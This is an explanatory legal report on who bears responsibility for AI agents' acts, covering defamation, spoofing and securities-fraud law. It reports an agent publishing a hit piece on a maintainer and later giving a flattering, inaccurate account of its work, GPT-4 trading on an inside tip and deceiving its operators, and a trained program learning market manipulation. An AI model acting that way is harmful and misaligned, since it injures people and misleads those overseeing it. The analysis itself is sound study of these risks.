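An attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words then appeared on the account's website. It portrayed him as an insecure gatekeeper who feared that software would replace him, and it used his coding record and personal information from elsewhere on the web. The account posted a link to the attack on the closed proposal. It later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

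People disagreed about who was responsible. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and the account autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with a blog post. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* criticized such stories as too credulous. Shambaugh asked for help with the timing, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, which hosts the project. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

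Nobody types for 59 hours straight, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running. But a person could have sent the agent an instruction at any point in those hours, so the pattern can't show whose idea the attack was.

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces much of the operator's account. The operator called the project a social experiment. They had set up an OpenClaw agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no one company had a full record.

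When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They wrote that after the criticism began, they told the agent only that "you should act more professional". Shambaugh quoted one clause of the denial as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding words suggest that the operator left out a "not", but a lawyer would still ask about it.

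The operator also published SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It included the instruction "Don't stand down" and a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God". OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an AI. He bases these estimates partly on writing style. The operator's post has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as if from a word processor, while the agent's posts have straight ones. Anyone could fake that difference, but it is hard to see why they would have planned it in advance.

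| Question | Evidence | Does it depend on the operator's word? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the account publish the attack? | The website and the linked comment on GitHub | No |
| Did software write it? | Speed, style and 59 hours of activity | Mostly not |
| Did the operator order it? | The operator's denial | Yes |
| Did the operator read it first? | The operator's denial | Yes |
| Who wrote the combative personality file? | A copy from the operator and a shorter one from the agent | Yes, since the operator could have supplied both |

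The operator's messages to the agent would answer most of the open questions. Shambaugh has no activity logs beyond GitHub, and the model companies may each hold only part of the record.

### The agent's own explanation

A second post on the same site, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), tells the story in the agent's voice and lists the commands for looking up Shambaugh's contributions, publishing the attack and linking to it. Investigators can check some of these commands against GitHub's records, but they can't check the motive that way. The post presents the attack as a fight against discrimination, which may describe what drove the agent's choices or may just reflect how such posts are usually written.

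*Two Hours of War* also omits the agent's failed first attempt. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), dated a day earlier, the agent began by mechanically replacing all 52 instances of a command across 20 files, and the project's automatic tests failed almost at once. *Two Hours of War* describes the work as starting with a careful analysis that found three safe places for the change.

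A language model explains an act by generating a plausible account from the text available to it, not by replaying the computation behind the act. It can do this even if the relevant log is missing. The wording of the question can also affect the account. If someone asks the printer agent why it ignored a limit of ten, it may well answer as if there was such a limit, whether or not one existed.

In a later GitHub comment, the agent wrote that its operator's guidance to stop arguing had come only after the attack. If true, that would help show that the operator wasn't supervising it closely. But the comment was muddled about whether the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. Notes that an agent makes while working are better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it makes them before anyone has asked it to justify anything, though they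 can still be wrong.

### Publication and fault

If Shambaugh sued the operator for defamation in an American court, he would need to identify a false statement of fact. Calling him insecure is probably opinion. Shambaugh says the attack also presented invented details as true, and those would be a better basis for a claim.

Publication means communicating the statement to someone other than its target, intentionally or through carelessness. The attack was public, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. An operator who never read the post could still have published it carelessly by giving the agent a website and telling it not to ask before responding. A person can also be liable for deliberately and unreasonably leaving up a defamatory statement that they know about and control. Because the operator kept the agent running for six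 days after the attack, this second route to liability may not require proof of who wrote the post.

A private individual who sues must show at least negligence. Shambaugh estimates a 25 per cent chance that a person deliberately published the attack and a 75 per cent chance that the operator let an agent with a combative personality publish it unsupervised. If a court considered that lack of supervision negligent, the operator would be at fault in either case. Much of the evidence comes from the operator's own statements.

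Shambaugh would have a much harder case if he were a public figure. Recklessness about the truth generally requires the speaker to have had serious doubts, and an operator who had not read the post had none when it appeared. Shambaugh could rely only on the 25 per cent, or on what the operator learned later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", which admits neither falsehood nor fault.

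He would also have to find the operator. American claimants can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order a website to disclose account details, but courts usually require some evidence of a valid claim before they identify an anonymous speaker. GitHub might supply only an email address created for the agent and the network address of a rented server, in which case he would next have to subpoena whoever rented out the server.

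### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows the harm that can follow when courts trust computer records too readily. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, generally had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

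In England and Wales, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement in a 1999 statute, and courts have since presumed that a computer worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. To challenge that presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence from Fujitsu's error records, which she usually couldn't see and might not have known about.

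The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. About 1,000 people were convicted, according to the public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025. In 2024, Parliament took the unusual step of quashing hundreds of convictions by statute.

Civil courts made similar mistakes. In 2007 the Post Office won a claim against Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £25,000, after the judge held that Castleton had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial, and the order to pay the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him.

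An agent's developer could similarly argue that the printer owner must have typed the order herself, because the log has no command from the agent at 2:14. This follows only if the agent logs every command, and she can't test whether it does without the developer's records of known faults.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice sought evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly. It is hard to decide which records a reform should cover, because courts can't hear from an engineer about every text message. A sensible minimum would be to require anyone relying on a disputed record to disclose the system's known errors and who could alter its data.

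### Getting a log into court

American courts admit electronic records fairly easily. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a computer system's output, the party can meet this standard by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Rule 902 allows a qualified person to certify a machine-generated record in writing instead of testifying, if the other side has notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

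An engineer could use this procedure to certify the printer agent's log. That would establish where the log came from, but the owner could still argue that it was incomplete, and the jury would decide how much to believe.

The rule against hearsay restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. Under the federal rules, only a person can make such a statement, so courts generally don't treat purely machine-generated output as hearsay. Whether the rule excludes *Two Hours of War* could therefore depend on who wrote it. If the agent wrote it without human direction, the rule probably wouldn't exclude it. If the operator wrote it, Shambaugh could use it against the operator, but the operator generally couldn't use it to support their own account. A judge might therefore have to form a view on who wrote the post before deciding whether the jury could read it.

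Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would tighten the test for admitting some machine output. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and that evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The judge would have to check that the output was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. A committee of the federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

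The proposal would cover a program that analyses a blog post and reports a 92 per cent chance that software wrote it. It probably wouldn't cover a plain list of time-stamped commands, which records events without drawing a conclusion from them, so it would do little about an incomplete log.

### When the records are gone

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it had a duty to keep for litigation, if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. The rule doesn't apply if the court can get the same information elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order what is needed to cure the harm, such as allowing evidence about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only if that party intended to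 keep them from the other side.

The duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a developer deletes every log after 30 days and the owner first complains on day 40, the court probably can't penalise the developer for the deletion. The owner should therefore write to both the developer and the seller on the morning she reads the confirmation, asking them to keep their records. Yao's proposal to shift the burden of proof to whoever controls the logging would go further than the present rule, because it could cover a developer that never kept a proper log.

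Rule 37(e) applies only to parties in the lawsuit. If Shambaugh sued the operator, GitHub would not be a party, so it was sensible for him to ask GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. Federal privacy law may prevent a communications provider from handing over message contents in response to a civil subpoena, although the provider can usually disclose account details.

### Certificates for AI agents

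Shambaugh concluded that the law needs a way to trace agents to the people who operate them. Arbel and colleagues agree, but they think "thin" identification of the human behind an act is not enough. They also want "thick" identification, which would distinguish AI agents from one another and identify lasting units with coherent goals.

Suppose the printer agent had divided its task among five copies of itself and a pricing agent from another company, and one of them had produced the figure of 1,000. Thin identification would connect the order to the owner, while thick identification would pick out the agent that made the error, so that the law could take its money or restrict its permissions. Arbel and colleagues think this would deter capable agents, whether or not they are conscious, because a penalty would leave them with fewer resources for their goals. They think human liability alone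 can't deter these agents when owners neither see nor control most of what their agents do.

One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An act would legally count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to others. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

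The company's assets are supposed to produce thick identity. An AI with any long-term goal needs computing power and money, so a managing AI would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and to audit them. Companies that shared control with the wrong AIs would lose their assets and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave as coherent units and avoid torts that would cost them money.

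They discuss three objections. The first is that the scheme treats programs too much like people. They answer that the law needs only predictable responses to incentives. That answer works if agents do protect assets in this way, which is a prediction about future systems. The second is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Fines would not restrain a company that no longer feared the courts. The third is that AI-run companies could gradually accumulate wealth and power at humans' expense, and the right to own property would make that easier.

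The scheme also works better for contracts than for torts. A seller can refuse an order that arrives without a certificate, but Shambaugh had no similar way to avoid being defamed. An operator who wanted to avoid liability would leave the agent unregistered. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, which would at least let a site such as GitHub turn away unregistered ones. People who run agents through ordinary human accounts would be harder to exclude.

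Even a valid certificate may not show who or what chose to act. Suppose the printer owner set up an A-corp and kept a copy of its certificate. An order for 1,000 printers would look the same to the seller whether the owner, the managing AI or a thief had used the certificate. The seller would know which company to bill and who owned it. If the company's account later accused the seller of dealing in stolen goods, the seller would need the prompts and tool calls to prove that the owner had ordered the accusation.

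## Who is liable for a manipulative trade placed by a program?

Every order on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), a futures exchange, must identify its operator and be labeled manual or automated. These records help investigators find the account and the program behind a trade, but they often don't settle who is liable for manipulation, because the main American rules against it depend on someone's intent.

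Manipulation means deliberately distorting a market price or misleading other traders about supply and demand. Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like a glut, and the price falls. Once the small order goes through, the trader cancels the large ones.

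Cancelling an order is normally legal. Michael Coscia, the defendant in that case, pointed out that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders. A single honest order and a single spoof can look identical in the exchange's records, because they differ only in whether the trader already meant to cancel when placing the order. If a program placed the order, a court has to decide whose intention counts.

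### Futures law and securities law

Several leading cases concern futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Futures are governed by the Commodity Exchange Act. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the act in civil cases, and the Department of Justice brings criminal ones. Since 2010 the act has expressly banned spoofing, which it defines as making a bid or offer while intending to withdraw it before it results in a trade.

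The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, which include shares and bonds. Securities law has no equivalent ban that names spoofing, so the SEC relies on general rules against fraud and manipulation. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025), the two main requirements for manipulation are a manipulative act and scienter, which here means intent.

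Prosecutors can also charge spoofing in futures markets as fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that their spoof orders were not a scheme to defraud.

### A program commissioned as a decoy

Coscia traded futures for about ten weeks in 2011 using two programs he had commissioned. In one cycle, his large buy orders pushed the price of copper futures up, and he sold five contracts. His orders to sell 184 contracts then pushed the price down, and he bought five at the lower price. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning him $1.4 million.

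No person decided on those orders individually. Prosecutors proved Coscia's intent from what he had asked for and how the programs behaved. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as another trader had filled part of a large order or all of a small one.

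The trading records matched this design:

- On the CME, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of his small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones.
- Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those from other high-frequency traders.
- His average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade. For other traders, the ratio was between 0.91 and 2.64.

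Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them, and some people did. When investigators asked why the programs protected only the large orders from being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in August 2017.

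Ripple distinguished spoofing from a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if the price reaches a certain level. A trader may hope the price never reaches that level, but wants the order to go through if it does. Coscia's programs were built to keep the large orders from going through.

The statute requires intent when the order is placed, but Coscia did not choose his orders one by one. The court readily found the intent in the specifications he had given his programmer, Park. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal similarly looked for knowledge in the design of a fixed program, but there the director had designed the program himself. Coscia's liability depended on his own purpose as Park's customer, and Park supplied the evidence of it.

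### The programmer in the dock

Prosecutors had less success against the developer Jitesh Thakkar, whose small Chicago firm, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. Edge began working for Sarao in 2011, after the May 2010 "flash crash" in which he allegedly played a part.

The Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Jitesh Thakkar* (2018) describes a "back of book" function in Sarao's software. The CME filled the earliest orders at each price first, and increasing an order's size sent it to the back of the queue. If Sarao had an order for 300 contracts, the software changed it to 299 and then back to 300 whenever other traders' orders joined the queue behind it. This moved his order behind theirs while keeping it visible.

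Edge charged $24,200 for the job, and its written description of the work included the words "he doesn't want to be hit on the join orders", where "hit" means filled. The indictment alleged that Sarao made more than $1 million by using the function and that other traders lost more than $10 million.

Thakkar had made no trades. According to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, he argued that the software had lawful uses, such as creating order types that some exchanges did not offer. His lawyer compared him to someone who sells a phone that the buyer later uses in a drug deal. The judge refused to tell jurors that they could convict Thakkar for deliberately ignoring a high probability that Sarao would use the software to spoof.

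According to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury then split 10–2 in his favour on the spoofing charges, and the government dropped the case in April 2019.

The CFTC had also sued. In September 2020 Edge agreed to pay $72,600 under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020). The consent order says Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof. Edge employees had watched him place simulated orders and heard him explain how the software should place and cancel them. The function also cancelled an order as soon as anyone filled part of it.

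Edge neither admitted nor denied these findings, and the CFTC agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar himself (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). The settlement therefore doesn't show that the CFTC would have won at trial, although it would have faced a lower standard of proof than the prosecutors did.

Both programs did what their customers wanted, and both had features that made large orders hard to fill. Park's evidence tied the design directly to Coscia's purpose. Sarao testified at Thakkar's trial, but prosecutors there also had to prove that Thakkar knew of Sarao's purpose and meant to help. Proving this would be even harder against the developer of a general-purpose software agent, who sells the same product to everyone and may never learn what a particular trader wants from it.

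### What an order label records

CME Rule 536.B requires traders to label every order correctly. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), apparently the exchange's latest notice on the subject, defines an automated order as one generated or routed without human intervention. A manual order is one that a person enters directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and that goes to the exchange immediately and in full.

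CME's *Amendments to Rule 536.B. ("Globex Order Entry")* (2020) requires each person to use a unique operator ID and firms to keep a record of every message for at least five years, with times accurate to the millisecond. A wrong label can cost an individual between $1,000 and $5,000, and a firm up to $10,000.

The hard case is an order that a person enters but an algorithm submits. Suppose a trader enters an order for 500 contracts, and her software sends it to the exchange in batches of ten to avoid moving the price. She chose what to buy and how much, but CME requires the automated label because the algorithm generates the orders that reach the exchange. The label is useful for tracking how orders arrive, but it is little help in finding out who chose the strategy.

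| How the order came about | Label | Who chose the strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| A trader types an order that goes straight to the exchange | Manual | Probably the trader |
| A trader types a large order and an algorithm splits it up | Automated | The trader, except for the timing |
| A program places decoy orders to its owner's specifications | Automated | The owner |
| A program learns to mislead the market by trial and error | Automated | Perhaps nobody |
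| A trader types in an order that an AI system recommended | Manual | Hard to say |

When a software agent operates a trader's ordinary trading screen, its orders are automated under CME's definition, but the trading software may detect only mouse clicks and label the orders manual.

The European Union requires more detail. An investment firm that reports a trade must identify which person or algorithm within the firm was responsible for the investment decision and which was responsible for execution. If the trader with the 500 contracts worked at such a firm, its report would name her for the decision and the algorithm for execution. If a person and an algorithm both took part in execution, the firm must decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance.

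Those reports cover only completed trades, but spoof orders aren't meant to result in trades. EU exchanges therefore have to keep similar details about all orders, including cancelled ones, and give them to regulators on request. But a code that identifies an algorithm as the decision-maker doesn't show who set the algorithm's goal or whether anyone expected it to mislead other traders.

### Liability without intent

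Regulators can avoid the question of intent by punishing poor controls. CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026), in force since August, bans spoofing and also covers recklessness, such as disregard for a trade's effect on the orderly conduct of the market. It describes recklessness as conduct so careless "that it is very difficult to believe the actor was not aware" of it. Claiming ignorance is no defence to intentional or reckless conduct, and investigators may consider how well a firm designed, tested and monitored its automated system.

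An accidental order does not break this rule. But a firm that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent such errors may breach its separate duty to supervise. The CFTC imposes a similar duty by regulation on the firms it registers, and brought *In the Matter of Gain Capital Group, LLC* under that regulation. Neither duty requires proof that anyone wanted to mislead the market.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed set credit limits or appear to be mistakes. The rule covers customers' orders as well as the broker's own.

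The Knight Capital case shows how the rule applies when nobody intended the trades. On 1 August 2012 the firm began using new trading code, but a technician had not copied it to one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for inadequate controls, and its liability did not depend on whether a person or a program chose the trades.

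These controls are better at catching runaway orders than subtle manipulation, because a spoof order can be well within a customer's credit limit. The duties fall on brokers and other regulated firms, so an amateur trader whose agent starts spoofing has no comparable duty to supervise it, although her broker may have to notice the pattern.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, placing orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price can be manipulation even if the regulator doesn't prove intent. The trader can argue in defence that the orders had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. Only the separate EU rules on criminal penalties require intent.

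### Programs that learn to manipulate

Coscia's intent was fairly easy to prove because he had asked for a decoy. Rauterberg and several colleagues tested whether a program might learn to manipulate a market without being asked to.

Researchers built a simulated stock market in which programs traded with one another. One program also held a contract whose value depended on the volume-weighted average price, which is the total money paid for the shares divided by the number traded. The researchers trained this program only to maximise its profit, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful actions over many attempts. They used two versions of the technique, one in which the program chose from a fixed list of actions and one in which it chose from a continuous range.

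With both versions, the program learned to trade at a loss to move the average price, because it gained more on the contract. Suppose, for example, that 100,000 shares have traded at $10 each, and the program has a contract to sell 200,000 shares at the average price. It buys 20,000 shares at $10.30, which raises the average to $10.05 ($1,206,000 ÷ 120,000). If the shares are worth $10, the program has overpaid by $6,000 but gains $10,000 on the contract, for a profit of $4,000.

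If a person did this deliberately, it would probably be illegal. The researchers had asked only for profit, so examining the instructions, as was done in Coscia's case, would reveal nothing incriminating. The program lost money to the other traders in the simulation, which left them better off overall and with little reason to report it. The main losers were people who held contracts tied to the average price.

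The experiment shows that such behaviour can emerge, but not that it is common. Rauterberg gives no figures for the size of the effect, and a simulated market is much simpler than a real one. The program also faced no punishment for manipulation. A trading firm could penalise the program for moving the price, or test for the behaviour before using it. If the firm saw the pattern and left the program running, a court could infer intent from that decision.

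### Using AI as an alibi

Insider trading raises the reverse problem, because a person may want to attribute her own decision to software. Suppose the printer owner learns from a friend at the manufacturer that its profits have doubled. She asks an AI system to analyse the manufacturer's shares, gets a favourable report and buys them. Axelrod and Engelmyer warn in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* that the report gives her a ready-made defence.

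The strength of her defense depends on where she is tried. Some federal courts require proof only that the trader knowingly possessed the inside information, so the report would hardly help her. Others require proof that she used the information, and there she could argue that she relied on the report instead. An SEC rule from 2000 adopts a test close to knowing possession, but courts have not applied it consistently and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

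An agent may also trade on inside information without being told to. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* describes an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's older GPT-4 model worked as a simulated trader under pressure. The model traded on an inside tip and then deceived its operators about it. Its account would have misled an investigator who relied on it.

### Does Congress need to act?

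These questions now affect ordinary investors. In an analysis published on LexBlog, lawyers at Husch Blackwell examined Robinhood's Agentic Trading. The service lets customers connect an outside AI agent to a separate brokerage account, and they can require the agent to ask before each trade or let it trade without asking. Either way, Robinhood's terms treat the agent's decisions as the customer's and make the customer responsible for them.

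Those terms can determine who bears a trading loss, but they can't prove what the customer intended. If her agent spoofed a market after she had told it only to make money, a prosecutor would need evidence that she intended the spoofing or at least knew about it. If a court thought there was a 60 per cent chance that she had asked for the tactic and a 40 per cent chance that the agent had found it alone, that might be enough for a civil penalty but would fall far short of the proof needed for a conviction.

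Regulators have mostly said that their existing rules apply. CFTC staff took that position in a December 2024 advisory, but the Husch Blackwell lawyers note that the staff did not explain how the intent requirements apply to autonomous systems. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, also treats its rules as technology-neutral. It has warned brokers that AI agents may exceed their authority and may make decisions that are hard to trace. Manabat found no SEC rule specifically about insider trading by AI.

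The case for relying on existing law is strongest for professional firms. Courts can infer intent from a program's design, some firms that ignore obvious warnings count as reckless, and supervision duties apply even to honest mistakes. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, is less confident in existing law. In *Agentic AI and securities law*, Davis Polk's 2026 summary of one of his articles, he describes manipulation law as "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", and says AI agents threaten that foundation directly. Another article in the series considers what Congress could learn from cryptocurrency regulation. The Husch Blackwell lawyers draw the same comparison and expect years of litigation over who is responsible unless Congress provides a clearer framework.

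The most specific proposal was the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would have removed the scienter requirement for people who deploy AI that violates securities law, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Rauterberg points out that this amounts to a negligence standard. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025.

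A rule like this would fill the gap that the simulation exposed, because a firm would have to show how it had tested its program instead of just denying bad intent. But a trader accused of spoofing would be better off claiming that she typed the orders herself, since the SEC would then have to prove intent. If she typed one large order and an AI system decided how to submit it, the court would first have to decide whether the violation was hers or the system's, and it could not tell from CME's automated label.

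## Who makes a statement to investors that software wrote?

The hard question in a manipulation case is usually why someone placed an order. When a company publishes a false statement, a court also has to decide who made it, because the main American rule against securities fraud treats the maker of a statement differently from people who draft it or pass it on.

Suppose the printer manufacturer is a listed company. At 7 a.m. a post on its official social media account gives quarterly revenue as $100 million, when the true figure is $80 million. The share price rises from $20 to $23, then falls back to $20 when the company corrects the post at noon. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $23 has lost $3,000.

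She would probably sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Part (a) of the rule bans schemes to defraud, part (b) bans making an untrue statement of a material fact, and part (c) bans conduct that operates as a fraud. Under part (b), she must prove six things:

- The defendant made a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important.
- The defendant had scienter.
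- The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
- She relied on the statement.
- She lost money.
- The falsehood caused her loss.

Most of these elements are fairly easy to prove here. Investors care about revenue, and the price fell when the truth came out. Courts usually presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements, so the investor need not have read the post herself. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss when it sues.

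Scienter is much harder for her to show, especially if she can't tell who or what wrote the post. A 1995 statute requires her complaint to state facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter, which the Supreme Court has read to mean one at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The statute also generally stops her from demanding the company's documents until the judge rules on whether the complaint is sufficient. She therefore has to make a convincing case about someone's state of mind before she can see the interaction log. The SEC, by contrast, can subpoena the log before it sues.

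### Makers and spreaders

The Supreme Court defined the maker of a statement in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). An investment adviser had helped write the Janus mutual funds' prospectuses. Shareholders in the adviser's parent company said the prospectuses misleadingly suggested that the adviser would discourage rapid trading that harmed long-term investors.

The Court decided five to four that the adviser had not made the statements, because the fund was a separate legal entity. Cooley's *Supreme Court limits 10b5 liability to companies and company officials making statements* explains that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether to communicate it. Attributing a statement to someone is strong evidence that they, and nobody else, made it. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making"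 a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* notes that the majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, since the person who delivers a speech controls its content and takes the credit or blame.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought that managers, directors and others could make a statement "separately or together", according to the Federalist Society. But under the majority's test, an outside developer whose software drafts a company's news is in much the same position as the speechwriter.

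Eight years later, Breyer wrote the majority opinion in *Lorenzo v. SEC*, which limited the effect of *Janus*. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed two prospective investors that a client had $10 million in "confirmed assets". He knew that the client had written off most of its assets and was worth less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the text and approved the emails, so the appeals court found that Lorenzo had not made the statements. The Supreme Court still held him liable under parts (a) and (c), because he had knowingly spread false statements with intent to defraud. Breyer added that liability would usually be inappropriate for someone only slightly involved, such as a mailroom clerk.

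Lorenzo had argued that the SEC should charge people like him only with aiding and abetting. Breyer answered that this charge requires somebody else to have broken the law, and the maker of a false statement may have lacked the necessary intent. A maker without that intent is more likely when software posts without review. Suppose the manufacturer's software agent posts the false revenue figure and an investor relations officer, knowing it is wrong, emails it to shareholders. There may be no guilty maker for her to have helped, but under *Lorenzo* she is liable for sending the email.

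### One false figure, three versions

In the first version, an executive typed the post. The company is a maker because the post appeared under its name. The executive could argue that this makes the company the only maker. But lower courts have accepted that a company and an officer can both make the same statement, and she decided what to say and whether to say it. She had scienter if she knew that revenue was $80 million, but probably not if she misread a spreadsheet, regardless of how much investors lost.

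In the second version, software drafted the post and she approved it without checking. She is still its maker, just as a speaker who doesn't read a speech beforehand still delivers it. But she honestly believed the figure, and ordinary carelessness is not scienter. The investor would have to show that she was reckless, for example by ignoring an obvious danger of misleading people.

A federal appeals court ruling from October 2025 may help the investor. Troutman (2025) reports that the Third Circuit accepted willful blindness, or an egregious refusal to "investigate the doubtful", as support for a strong inference of scienter when the facts that went undiscovered made the statement false. If the executive knew that the software had invented two figures that month, approving a third without checking it might well qualify. If the software had been accurate for two years, she was probably just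 careless. A log showing that she clicked "approve" after two seconds would prove that she hadn't checked the figure, but not that she had reason to doubt it.

In the third version, a software agent wrote and posted the figure without review. Rule 10b-5 applies to "any person", which excludes the agent. Under *Janus*, the maker of a statement is whoever has authority over it. The company is the obvious maker here because it let the agent use the account, could have restricted what the agent posted and could delete the post. The company might argue that nobody there chose the words, but it shouldn't be able to give up its authority just by arranging for nobody to read its posts.

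The name on a post is misleading evidence of who made it, however, when an intruder wrote it. In January 2024, someone took over the SEC's X account and falsely announced under the agency's name that it had approved bitcoin funds.

Scienter is much harder to find in the third version. The executive who allowed unreviewed posts might have been reckless if she had ignored warnings. If the agent had been reliable and nobody knew about the post, perhaps no person had the required state of mind. The defendant is easy to find here, unlike the "vanishing defendant" in the title of Joe Hall's article, which Davis Polk summarised. The investor can sue the company but still lose because she can't prove scienter.

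Events after 7 a.m. could save the investor's claim. Suppose the finance chief notices the post at nine and leaves it up until noon because she likes the share price. Courts disagree about when a company must correct an earlier statement, but people who bought after nine would have a much better case than those who bought before.

The company made the statement in all three versions, but if nobody can tell which version is true, the investor loses unless she shows that scienter is more likely than not.

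### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

A company can have scienter (a guilty state of mind) only through people, and the federal appeals courts disagree about which people count. Ligansky (2024) describes the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits as applying a strict version of *respondeat superior* (an employer's vicarious liability). Those courts look for scienter in someone responsible for the statement, which in the Fifth Circuit includes officials who approved it or supplied information for it.

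The Eleventh Circuit applied its rule to the household goods company Tupperware. According to Carlton Fields' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Class Action*, lower-level officials allegedly knew of a fraudulent sales scheme, but their knowledge didn't count because they were not "responsible for" statements by the chief executive and chief financial officer.

The Sixth Circuit goes further by including senior managers who recklessly disregard or tolerate a false statement after the company issues it. This would cover the finance chief who left the post up, even if she had nothing to do with the software.

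Some courts will infer a company's scienter without identifying a guilty individual if the falsehood is dramatic enough. In 2008 the Seventh Circuit gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Someone senior enough to know the truth would surely have approved that announcement. The inference is weaker if a software agent can publish company news without approval. The company could rebut the inference by pointing to that arrangement, but it would then have to explain why letting the agent announce sales figures unsupervised was not itself reckless.

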